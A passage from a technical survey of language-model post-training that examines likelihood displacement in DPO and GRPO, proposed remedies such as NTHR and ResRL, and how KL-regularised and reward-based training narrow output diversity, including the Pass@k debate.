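They also tested two fixes on the original dataset. One kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, measured by a length-adjusted CHES score. The adjustment is necessary because hidden vectors for different answers nearly always have positive inner products, so a rejected answer would otherwise get a high score just for being long. The other fix kept all the pairs and added a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred answer. Both prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs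 gave similar results, but above that the refusal rate fell again.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO usually has such effects. DPO has improved many instruction-following models, and displacement in those models may be mostly benign because many answers are acceptable. But the result applies to a common situation, since any developer who runs further rounds of preference training on a partly aligned model will generate many pairs of similar answers.

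### The same problem in GRPO

GRPO trains on answers sampled from the current policy and compares groups of answers instead of pairs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a milder form of displacement in GRPO, called lazy likelihood displacement, in which the log-probability of correct answers falls, or rises by less than some small amount.

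They measured this effect separately for each mathematics question. They sampled eight answers and kept the question only if some were correct and others incorrect. Starting from the original model each time, they made a single GRPO update and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. They then repeated this with all negative advantages set to zero.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the GRPO update made correct answers less likely on a substantial share of questions. In two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, it made correct answers only very slightly more likely on many questions. Removing the negative gradients made the increase several times larger on many of the affected questions. On some questions, though, the larger Qwen model's correct answers gained more probability with negative gradients than without them.

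The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question asked how many odd primes are below 30. In a correct answer, the model listed the primes and the odd numbers, found the overlap and counted nine. In a wrong answer, it followed the same steps but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight. GRPO penalised every token in the wrong answer equally, including those in the correct steps. In another case, the model gave the right answer in the wrong format.

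The size of the penalty makes this worse, because GRPO penalises wrong answers most on questions the model usually solves, where they may well be near-misses. If the model gets seven of eight attempts right, the wrong one has seven times as much weight as each correct one.

Deng and colleagues extended the theory of Razin and colleagues to groups, and used it to score each token in a wrong answer by how much penalizing it would reduce the probability of the correct answers. A token scores high when its hidden vector resembles those in the correct answers and the model's prediction errors at the two positions are similar. Words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high in the example above. Their method, NTHR, reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. In the single-update test, it removed these penalties entirely, and the correct answers then gained more probability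 than under GRPO on every question. Removing the same number of penalties at random helped much less.

Raising the likelihood of correct answers did not as clearly raise accuracy. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model without negative gradients raised that likelihood the most on many questions, but the model averaged 39.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for GRPO and 41.9% for NTHR. The likelihood test measures the probability of the correct answers that the model sampled, and a policy can become more accurate without making those more likely, for instance by moving probability to other correct answers.

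Across five training setups, NTHR's average score was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO's, but single problems strongly affect these averages. Qwen2.5-3B showed the largest average gain. Its score on the AMC competition rose by 12.5 points, or five of the 40 problems, while its scores on the larger MATH500 and Olympiad sets fell by 1.0 and 3.1 points.

*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in training that relies mainly on negative gradients. It starts from Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives correct answers one-tenth of their usual weight. Relying more on negative gradients should increase the damage to steps that correct and wrong answers share.

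Their analysis uses a simple property of a network's last layer. The gradient there is the product of two vectors: the prediction error at the logits, δ, and the hidden vector, x. For any two tokens,

inner product of gradients = ⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩ × ⟨x₁, x₂⟩.

This formula combines the earlier explanations, at least for the last layer. The first factor, ⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩, accounts for the squeezing effect. For two different tokens after the same prefix, it equals Σ π(k)² − π(w) − π(l), the expression from the four-answer example, which was 0.285 for B and D. The second factor is the similarity of representations, and entanglement is the product of the two factors. The formula omits changes to the hidden vectors during training, which produced the "No" over "Never" result.

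ResRL reduces a penalty when the second factor could be large:

1. Collect hidden vectors from up to 4,096 tokens in the correct answers to a prompt.
2. Find the 64 directions along which these vectors vary most.
3. For each token in a wrong answer, measure how much of its hidden vector lies outside those directions.
4. Give the token nearly the full penalty if that remainder is large, and a reduced penalty if it is small.

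Lin and colleagues prove that a larger remainder lowers an upper bound on the similarity between the token and the correct answers. The bound doesn't show that a token with a small remainder causes harm, and the method ignores the first factor, so it can spare tokens that would have done no harm.

With 8 directions, the method missed much of what correct answers had in common and penalised shared steps. With 128 or more, the chosen directions also began to capture errors, and training became unstable.

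The next table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 35.9 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 47.5 | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| ResRL | 48.6 | 57.0 | 64.7 |

ResRL had the best average at each size, but not the best score on every benchmark. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 77.8% on MATH500, the same as before training, while GRPO scored 79.9%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 50.8% on AIME 2024, while Weighted-REINFORCE scored 55.4%. Accuracy also cannot show whether ResRL works by reducing lazy displacement, because softer penalties could help for other reasons, such as slowing the drift that Decugis and colleagues found in runs weighted towards failures.

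### Remedies and their costs

The remedies for displacement change different parts of the update, and each gives something up.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term on the preferred answer | adds a positive gradient | control over the rejected answer, which may rise |
| Normalised gradients | gives both gradients the same length | extra computation to obtain the two gradients separately |
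| Filtering similar pairs | removes data | most of the dataset, including near-misses |
| Lower penalties on shared tokens | reweights tokens within wrong answers | pressure on errors that resemble correct steps |
| Bounded negative term | shrinks the penalty as the bad answer becomes rare | pressure on bad answers that are already rare |

The most common remedy is to add a likelihood term to the loss. CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, three relatives of DPO, add −λ log π of the preferred answer, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on that answer alongside the preference comparison. DPOP adds its term only when the preferred answer is less likely than it was under the reference model, and otherwise behaves like DPO. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on TL;DR, all four methods made the preferred summaries more likely.

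Under their formulas, giving the preferred answer more weight can also make the rejected answer more likely. If the preferred answer has weight a and the rejected answer weight b, the preferred answer becomes more likely when the inner product of their gradients, g_w and g_l, is below (a/b)‖g_w‖². The rejected answer becomes less likely when the inner product is below (b/a)‖g_l‖². Raising a makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their inner product is 0.9. With equal weights of 1, the preferred answer changes by +0.1 and the rejected one by −0.1. Raising a to 1.5 changes them by +0.60 and +0.35, so both become more likely. For a refusal dataset, this could be worse than the preferred answer becoming less likely.

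Yuan and colleagues propose setting a/b to the ratio of the gradient lengths, ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖. Both conditions then hold for any pair, because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. In the earlier case, with lengths of 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2, the preferred answer would change by +0.8 instead of −0.2. The guarantee applies to small steps on a single pair. In a batch, the update for one pair can still lower the probability of another pair's preferred answer.

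Filtering removes similar pairs before training without changing the loss, but those pairs may be the most useful data. The experiments of Di and colleagues suggest that plausible errors are more informative negatives than obvious ones, and plausible errors usually resemble correct answers closely. Discarding similar pairs may do little harm when training a model to refuse, because a refusal and a harmful answer differ in almost every word. In mathematics, where a wrong solution may contain a single faulty step, it could remove much of the useful training signal. The token-level methods, NTHR and ResRL, keep these examples and try to direct the penalty at the fault. They depend on the network representing the fault differently from the correct steps, which it may not do when the fault is a wrong digit in a familiar calculation.

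The remaining approach limits the negative gradient. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − π(y)), multiplies the ordinary negative gradient by π(y)/(1 − π(y)). D has probability 0.05, so this factor is about 0.05, and one step raises A by less than 0.01 instead of 0.11. This nearly eliminates the squeeze, but also the pressure on D. The loss acts mainly on likely answers, which is reasonable for repetitive or clumsy text but less so for a rare answer that would be dangerous if it appeared.

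Negative preference optimisation serves a different purpose, unlearning, in which developers want a model to forget particular text and have no preferred answer to put in its place. It keeps only the rejected half of DPO. With r for the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

and the negative gradient has a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the model forgets. With β = 1, it is 0.18 once the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability. With β = 0.1 it is still 0.89, and as β approaches zero the method turns into plain negative gradients. Since the first step has full weight whatever the value of β, the first step on D still adds 0.11 to A. The bound limits how long the squeezing continues, which matters most when training returns to the same stored answers many times.

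A pairwise loss can use a similar bound by shrinking only the rejected answer's gradient as that answer becomes rare. This removes some of the damage but breaks the cancellation that left the other answers' logits unchanged. With weights of 1, a full step on B over D gives probabilities of about (0.53, 0.24, 0.22, 0.02). If the bound has reduced D's weight to zero, only the positive gradient on B remains. B then reaches 0.30, but most of that gain comes from A, the other good answer, and the rejected answer D ends slightly higher than it began.

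## Why these objectives narrow the range of answers

A and B are equally good answers in the four-answer example, yet many updates in earlier sections made A more likely and B less likely. At least three things can cause this narrowing. The optimal policy may itself have little variety. Training may concentrate probability on a few answers long before it reaches the optimum. And a batch of samples may miss a good answer by chance. Reverse KL plays a part in some of these causes but not all, although papers often attribute the whole effect to it.

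### How much variety the target has

With a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), as derived earlier. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined how varied this target is by dividing the probability of one answer by that of another. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

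π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and A stays six times as likely as B whatever β is. Lowering β removes the bad answers but never gives B a larger share of the good ones. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain why:

−KL(π || π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The penalty therefore amounts to two bonuses. The entropy bonus favours an even split, and the bonus for answers that are likely under the reference model favours A. They balance at a 6 to 1 split in favour of A.

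Unequal rewards have a much larger effect because the ratio depends exponentially on the difference. If A earns 1.0, B earns 0.9 and β is 0.02, A is about 890 times as likely as B, even though a gap of 0.1 could easily be an error in the reward model. If the rewards are swapped and β stays the same, B is about 25 times as likely as A. With the swapped rewards, the two answers are equally likely only when β is 0.1/log 6, or about 0.056, and their probabilities are within a factor of three of each other only when β is between about 0.035 and 0.14.

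GX-Chen and colleagues checked this prediction in a simulation with 100 possible tokens. One group of tokens had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1.0 but was less likely under the reference model. The formula predicted that the optimal policy would switch from the first group to the second at a β of about 0.13, and the trained policy switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10. They describe a β of 0.001 as common in practice. At that setting, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

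When correct answers all earn the same reward, the objective is less harmful to diversity than the paper's title implies. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers, so if the reference model uses one method of proof a thousand times as often as another, the optimal policy will too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) attributes a loss of diversity on school-level mathematics to the verifiable reward, which it says concentrates probability on the dominant correct strategy. A binary reward with a KL penalty does not do this at its optimum, so if the explanation is right, the concentration must happen before training reaches that optimum.

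*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It infers that the policy cannot collapse, because the target gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. The premise is correct, but that probability can be too small to matter. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and a β of 0.001, B's probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so no developer would see that answer. A softmax with finite logits also gives every answer a positive probability, with or without a penalty, so this property does not distinguish a varied language model from a collapsed one. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

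### Why a forward KL penalty is not enough

Forward KL has a reputation for preserving variety, so an obvious remedy is to penalise KL(π_ref || π) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / [Λ − r(y)],

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so A is again six times as likely as B. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and a β of 0.02, Λ is about 1.012 and A is about 55 times as likely as B. That is a much smaller ratio than 890, but B still has a probability of less than 2%.

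Adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward does not make the whole objective a forward KL to a fixed target. The penalty averages over the reference model's answers, but the reward term still averages over the policy's own. When GX-Chen and colleagues tried to match the gradient to that of a forward KL, the target depended on the current policy, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. A developer who adds this penalty therefore can't count on mode-covering behaviour. Shah and colleagues found that GRPO's usual penalty acts like a token-level forward KL, so the same caution applies to GRPO.

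Filtering the model's own answers approximates minimising a true forward KL to π*. That minimisation would not make B more likely relative to A either, because the minimum is π* itself, where A is still six times as likely as B if their rewards are equal.

### How the path of training favours common answers

Without a KL penalty, the exact gradient of the average reward changes each logit by π(y) times the advantage, which is why the first REINFORCE step raises A's logit by 0.18 and B's by only 0.03. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this factor of π(y) makes collapse unavoidable. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for very small steps, the log of the ratio between two outcomes i and j grows at the rate

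π(i) a(i) − π(j) a(j),

where a is the advantage. An outcome that is slightly more common receives a larger update, which makes it more common still.

In the four-answer example, A and B have the same advantage, so exp(−z) falls at the same rate for both and the difference exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) stays constant. If the logits start as log-probabilities, this difference is 10 − 1.67, or 8.33. As training continues, exp(−z_A) approaches zero and A's logit rises without limit. But exp(−z_B) can't fall below 8.33, so B's logit can rise by at most log(10/8.33), or 0.18, during training.

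Most of the narrowing happens after most of the bad answers have been removed. Ten steps of the average update cut the probability of bad answers from 30% to about 7% and raise the ratio of A to B from 6 to about 16. About sixty more steps cut bad answers to 1% but raise the ratio to more than 50. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the related argument that every update of this kind sharpens a language model's policy, so sharpening alone does not explain when training stops extending the range of problems the model can solve. The paper calls most updates in standard training "overtraining" because they sharpen the policy without meaningfully extending that range.

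Sinha and colleagues overstate two claims. They say in their abstract that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in rewards, but under their own theorem the ratio of A to B grows even though that difference is zero. They also say that the argument holds when all rewards are equal, but then every advantage is zero and the exact gradient changes nothing. The effect on two equally good answers therefore depends on the presence of worse ones.

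Sinha and colleagues also claim that the result holds with or without KL regularisation. This conflicts with the analysis of the target, since a KL penalty gives the objective a single optimum, with A and B at 6 to 1, and exact training would eventually return to it. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove that REINFORCE and GRPO lose diversity, but only for training without the penalty. The return to the optimum can be very slow, though. Suppose a developer adds a penalty with a β of 0.02 when bad answers are down to 1%. The reward still widens the log-ratio of A to B by about 0.010 per step, while the penalty narrows it by about 0.002. Sinha and colleagues' claim may therefore describe the result of an ordinary-length training run with a weak penalty better than the optimum does.

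In one experiment, an agent moves through a grid towards two goals with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths lead to the first goal and seven to the second, so a policy that chose evenly among these paths would reach the first goal five times as often as the second. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both goals early in training but ended up reaching the first almost every time, so a failure to discover the second goal can't explain the result. Training used limited samples throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from the expected update and how much from chance.

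### The argument about the update equation

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an earlier forum post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, attributes mode collapse to the way PPO computes advantages. In Turner's example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The two words start equally likely. The value estimate starts at 0 and is set to the latest reward after each sample.

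1. The model samples "wedding". The advantage is 1, the probability of "wedding" rises to 0.73 and the value estimate becomes 1.
2. The model samples "party". The advantage is −0.5, so "wedding" rises to 0.82 and the value estimate falls to 0.5.
3. The next time the model samples "wedding", the advantage is +0.5, and its probability rises to 0.88.

Every later switch between the words widens the gap between their logits by another 0.5, without limit. Turner objected that a fixed reward should produce a fixed amount of updating. He proposed subtracting the estimated value of the chosen word instead of the average value of the prompt. In the example, the logits then settle at 1 and 0.5, which gives "wedding" a probability of 62%.

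Several replies disputed the diagnosis. One commenter wrote that the value estimate oscillates only because its learning rate is constant, and that this does not cause mode collapse. Turner answered that his version converges even with a constant rate. Another commenter blamed insufficient exploration, where the policy becomes greedy based on the few answers it has tried.

The commenter was right that oscillation isn't necessary. With an exact baseline, the gap between the logits grows on average by p(1 − p) per step, where p is the probability of "wedding". This growth is 0.25 at the start and about 0.01 once p reaches 0.99. It never reaches zero, so Turner's complaint about unlimited updating still holds. More exploration wouldn't change the outcome either, because "wedding" gets a higher reward and the optimal policy without a penalty is to say only "wedding".

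Whether that is a fault depends on the rewards. Commenters pointed out that a policy choosing between ice cream and a slap in the face, or between saving a life and committing murder, should put all its probability on the better option. Turner replied that rewards shape how a model makes decisions and need not define what is best. His argument is strongest where a small difference in reward does not reflect a real difference in quality. It has little bearing on A and B, which have the same reward.

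Einhorn tested the change on a small transformer playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, which alternates between cooperating and defecting. The modified version kept a mixed strategy, but its results varied between runs and it may have been drifting towards random choice. Turner later wrote that evidence had convinced him RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had thought.

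### Good answers missed by chance

Limited sampling can also remove good answers. If the odds are 6 to 1 against B on each draw, a batch of eight good answers contains no B 29% of the time, and B then gets no positive gradient.

*F-GRPO* (2026) analyses how often a group of N answers changes the policy while missing a rare correct answer. Groups with equal rewards don't count, because their advantages are all zero. Let μ be the probability of a correct answer and τ the probability of the rare one. The chance of an update that misses the rare answer is then

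(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The table gives this chance for the four-answer policy and for a version in which B has probability 0.01 and A has 0.69.

| Group size | B at 0.10 | B at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 41% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% |
| 8 | 41% | 87% |
| 16 | 19% | 85% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 53% |

Small groups often produce no update, and large groups usually include B, so the risk is highest for medium-sized groups. The rarer the answer, the larger a group must be to be above that range.

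B usually loses probability when it is missing from the group. Suppose a group contains six A and two C. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so B's logit doesn't change, but A's gain outweighs C's loss in the softmax, and averaging the update over the eight answers lowers B from 0.10 to 0.08. If one of the six correct answers were B, it would still fall to 0.09, and if two were, it would stay at 0.10. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this fall as a general result for unsampled correct answers, but whether B falls depends on which answers are common. If A and C swapped starting probabilities and the group contained two A and six C, B would rise to about 0.11.

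*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes two biases in how correct answers gain probability. Answers that were more likely under the base model are more likely to gain any probability, and their gains are larger, in proportion to their starting probability. The first bias is consistent with the effect of limited sampling. The second would not by itself narrow the range of correct answers, because proportional gains leave the ratios between their probabilities unchanged. For example, if one answer rises from 0.60 to 0.86 and another from 0.10 to 0.14, both rise by about 43%.

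Training on one prompt can also reduce the variety of answers to other prompts, which an example with one prompt and independent logits cannot show. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared the answers sampled during training with the same number drawn from the base model. The trained policy solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the base model, and it gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not solved. With a group baseline, a question with only wrong answers produces no reward-based update, so the reduced variety on such questions would have to come from training on other questions through shared parameters.

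### Is reverse KL the cause?

Li, Li and colleagues, who introduced the DMPO method in 2026, take the common view that GRPO's mode collapse comes from the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. This behaviour, they write, reinforces the first high-reward answer found instead of maintaining several.

Training often reduces variety even without a reverse KL in the objective, so this explanation is incomplete. Reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimizing a reverse KL only when the objective includes the KL penalty, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out, and much training with verifiable rewards omits it. Dang and colleagues' proof of collapse covers training without the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues found that plain training lost variety whether the penalty was a forward or reverse KL.

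The claim is more accurate about the path of training, since reverse KL training gives rare answers little weight. Its gradient multiplies each answer's contribution by the answer's probability, π(y). But the plain reward gradient has the same factor, so the low weight comes from averaging over the policy's own samples, with or without a KL term. The gradient of a forward KL to an explicit target does not have that factor. DMPO approximates such a loss, but it also builds a new target in which sampled answers have probabilities proportional to their rewards. A gain in variety could therefore come from the new target, the direction of the divergence or both.

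An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the target does not fully explain the collapse either. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty settled on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, and the others on 2. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps 1 more likely than 2, so the runs that settled on 2 had moved away from their target. Chance and the path of training must explain those runs and may explain many of the others, although the published 2026 version of the paper says that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

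If the objective had a KL penalty, a perfect optimiser with exact gradients and unlimited time would remove both of these causes. It would not change the target, so the ratio of A to B would end at 6 to 1 with equal rewards and at 890 to 1 with the small reward difference in the earlier example. Without a penalty, binary rewards make every split between A and B equally optimal, so the algorithm determines which split training reaches. Exact gradient ascent on the average reward moves towards A alone, while exact filtering followed by supervised fine-tuning stops at 6 to 1.

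## How much variety is lost in practice

Early evidence that RLHF reduces variety consisted mostly of anecdotes and simple word-overlap scores. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO and a KL penalty. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model and measured variety in three ways. The lexical measure counted distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. The semantic measure used a second network to convert each summary into a vector, then averaged the distance between pairs of vectors. The logical measure used a classifier to judge whether sentences from two summaries implied or contradicted each other.

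The RLHF summaries were much less varied than the supervised ones in wording and meaning, but did not differ meaningfully on the logical measure. Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. The gap was smaller, but it suggested that RLHF draws a model towards one style whatever the input. Choosing the best of 16 supervised samples with the same reward model didn't reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the drop under RLHF.

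Alongside the loss of variety, RLHF gave better answers. Judged by GPT-4, RLHF summaries beat reference summaries more often than summaries from supervised fine-tuning did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data. In a separate instruction-following test, quality fell much less with RLHF than with supervised fine-tuning when instructions were unfamiliar and had several steps. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

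Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries. This trend can't continue indefinitely as the penalty grows, since a strong enough penalty would leave the supervised model unchanged. But the result shows that developers can't count on a moderately stronger penalty to restore variety.

### What the measures can miss

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
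|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | uncertainty about the next token | whether that uncertainty affects the meaning |
| Distinct word sequences | variety of wording | paraphrases count as variety |
| Embedding distance | variety of meaning, as a second network represents it | different methods in similar language |
| Contradiction between answers | logical disagreement | whether the cause is a difference of view or an error |
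| Pass@k | whether any of k answers is correct | how many different correct answers there are |

Token entropy and variety between whole answers can differ widely. Suppose two policies each write 100-token answers. The first splits evenly between two solution methods at the first token and is deterministic afterwards, so its entropy averages 0.007 nats per token. The second always uses the same method but splits evenly between two synonyms at 20 positions and is deterministic elsewhere, so its entropy is twenty times higher. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes token-level variety from variety between outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

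### Losses at each stage of training

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity against the supervised model, so their comparison leaves out any diversity already lost in supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses the pre-trained model as its baseline instead. It covers 13 checkpoints of 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family, whose weights and training data are public. For each prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to stories and contested questions, it samples 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6.

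The checkpoints belong to three lineages:

- Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. Their supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. They started from the supervised Think model and went through the same three stages, but their supervised data came from more sources, including several GPT models.
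- RL-Zero models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the pre-trained model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
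| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The first Instruct figure compares the supervised Instruct model with the pre-trained model, but Instruct training began from a Think model that had already lost 62 points. The second round of supervised fine-tuning therefore restored 24 points. More varied data may explain this, though according to the study, the recovery also reflects the effect of retraining a collapsed model.

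Here too, the results depended on the measure. The Vendi score, which converts embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of a possible 16, while lexical variety mostly held steady or rose. On story prompts, the Think model's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model's stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied. But the reinforcement learning stage reduced lexical variety on nearly all tasks in Olmo 3, which is consistent with the lexical loss that Kirk and colleagues found between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

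To test whether reasoning before answering causes the loss of variety, the study made the Think models skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on a set of geometry problems, but variety did not recover. The study removed the reasoning traces before measuring anything, so a Think model might still reason in several ways before writing the same solution.

### Training data or loss function

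The study's abstract attributes the loss of variety to the composition of the training data. Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods, but Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost much of its variety in DPO. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, but it can only preserve the variety in its data. Think learned to reproduce the narrow range of outputs from two teachers with similar training, which left little variety for DPO to remove.

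However, the two lineages finished at almost the same level. The study's discussion therefore suggests that the data determines only when and how sharply variety disappears, while the final level probably depends on the algorithm. It also suggests that raising this level would require changes such as using a forward KL, adding an entropy constraint or removing the KL penalty.

Neither conclusion comes from a controlled test. Think and Instruct differed in both their starting checkpoints and their data, and no experiment changed the loss while holding the data fixed. RL-Zero's 93% may not mean that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself. These models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the pre-trained model and 93% for Think, so on that task, at least, they may have kept their variety because training changed them so little.

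### When less variety is better

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes or harmful answers. If training removed C and D from the four-answer example and left A six times as likely as B, entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.41, but the model would lose no good answers. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, a model that refused every unsafe request in identical words would have been safer than one that sometimes complied.

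*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separated the two kinds of loss of variety by measuring embedding distance among all answers and then among only the correct ones. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers varied widely by task.

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
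| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

Nearly all the apparent loss of variety on HumanEval came from the removal of wrong programs. But sentence embeddings capture differences between programs only crudely. When the study compared the programs' syntax trees, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions had similar structures.

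Variety among attempts also affects how much a developer gains by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this raised the pre-trained model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference is unavoidable, because the Think model is already right 93% of the time and has little room to improve. Two models that both scored about 49% on algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. Correct solutions all count toward the same final answer however they reach it, so their variety probably doesn't cause the gain directly. But a model with more varied correct solutions may also make more scattered errors, and then no single wrong answer is as likely to outnumber the correct one.

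Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, concentrating on it makes the error more consistent.

### The dispute over Pass@k

Another test is pass@k at large k, which measures how many problems a model can solve at all given enough attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

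Yue and colleagues tracked a training run in which Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised Pass@k at every k they tested.

Lower entropy explained only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's improved its Pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the original model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left Pass@1 about the same and made Pass@128 much worse. The KL penalty in Kirk and colleagues' experiments didn't help either. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

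The original model's lead at large k comes from solutions it rarely gives. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, at least one of 1,024 samples will be correct about 87% of the time. This lead is useful to a developer who can check a thousand answers automatically, but almost useless to someone who reads only one.

One objection is that some of these rare successes are lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. On ordinary Pass@k, the original model caught up with the trained one, as before. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model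 stayed ahead on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 for every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and the policy reasons correctly with probability p. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

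correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and p = 0.3, these come to about +1.00 and −0.43. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. But each lucky guess still receives a positive advantage, and in their own training run many right answers still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps. The argument also concerns the average chance of correct reasoning on a training problem. It doesn't rule out the loss of rare solutions to other problems, which is what Pass@k at large k detects.

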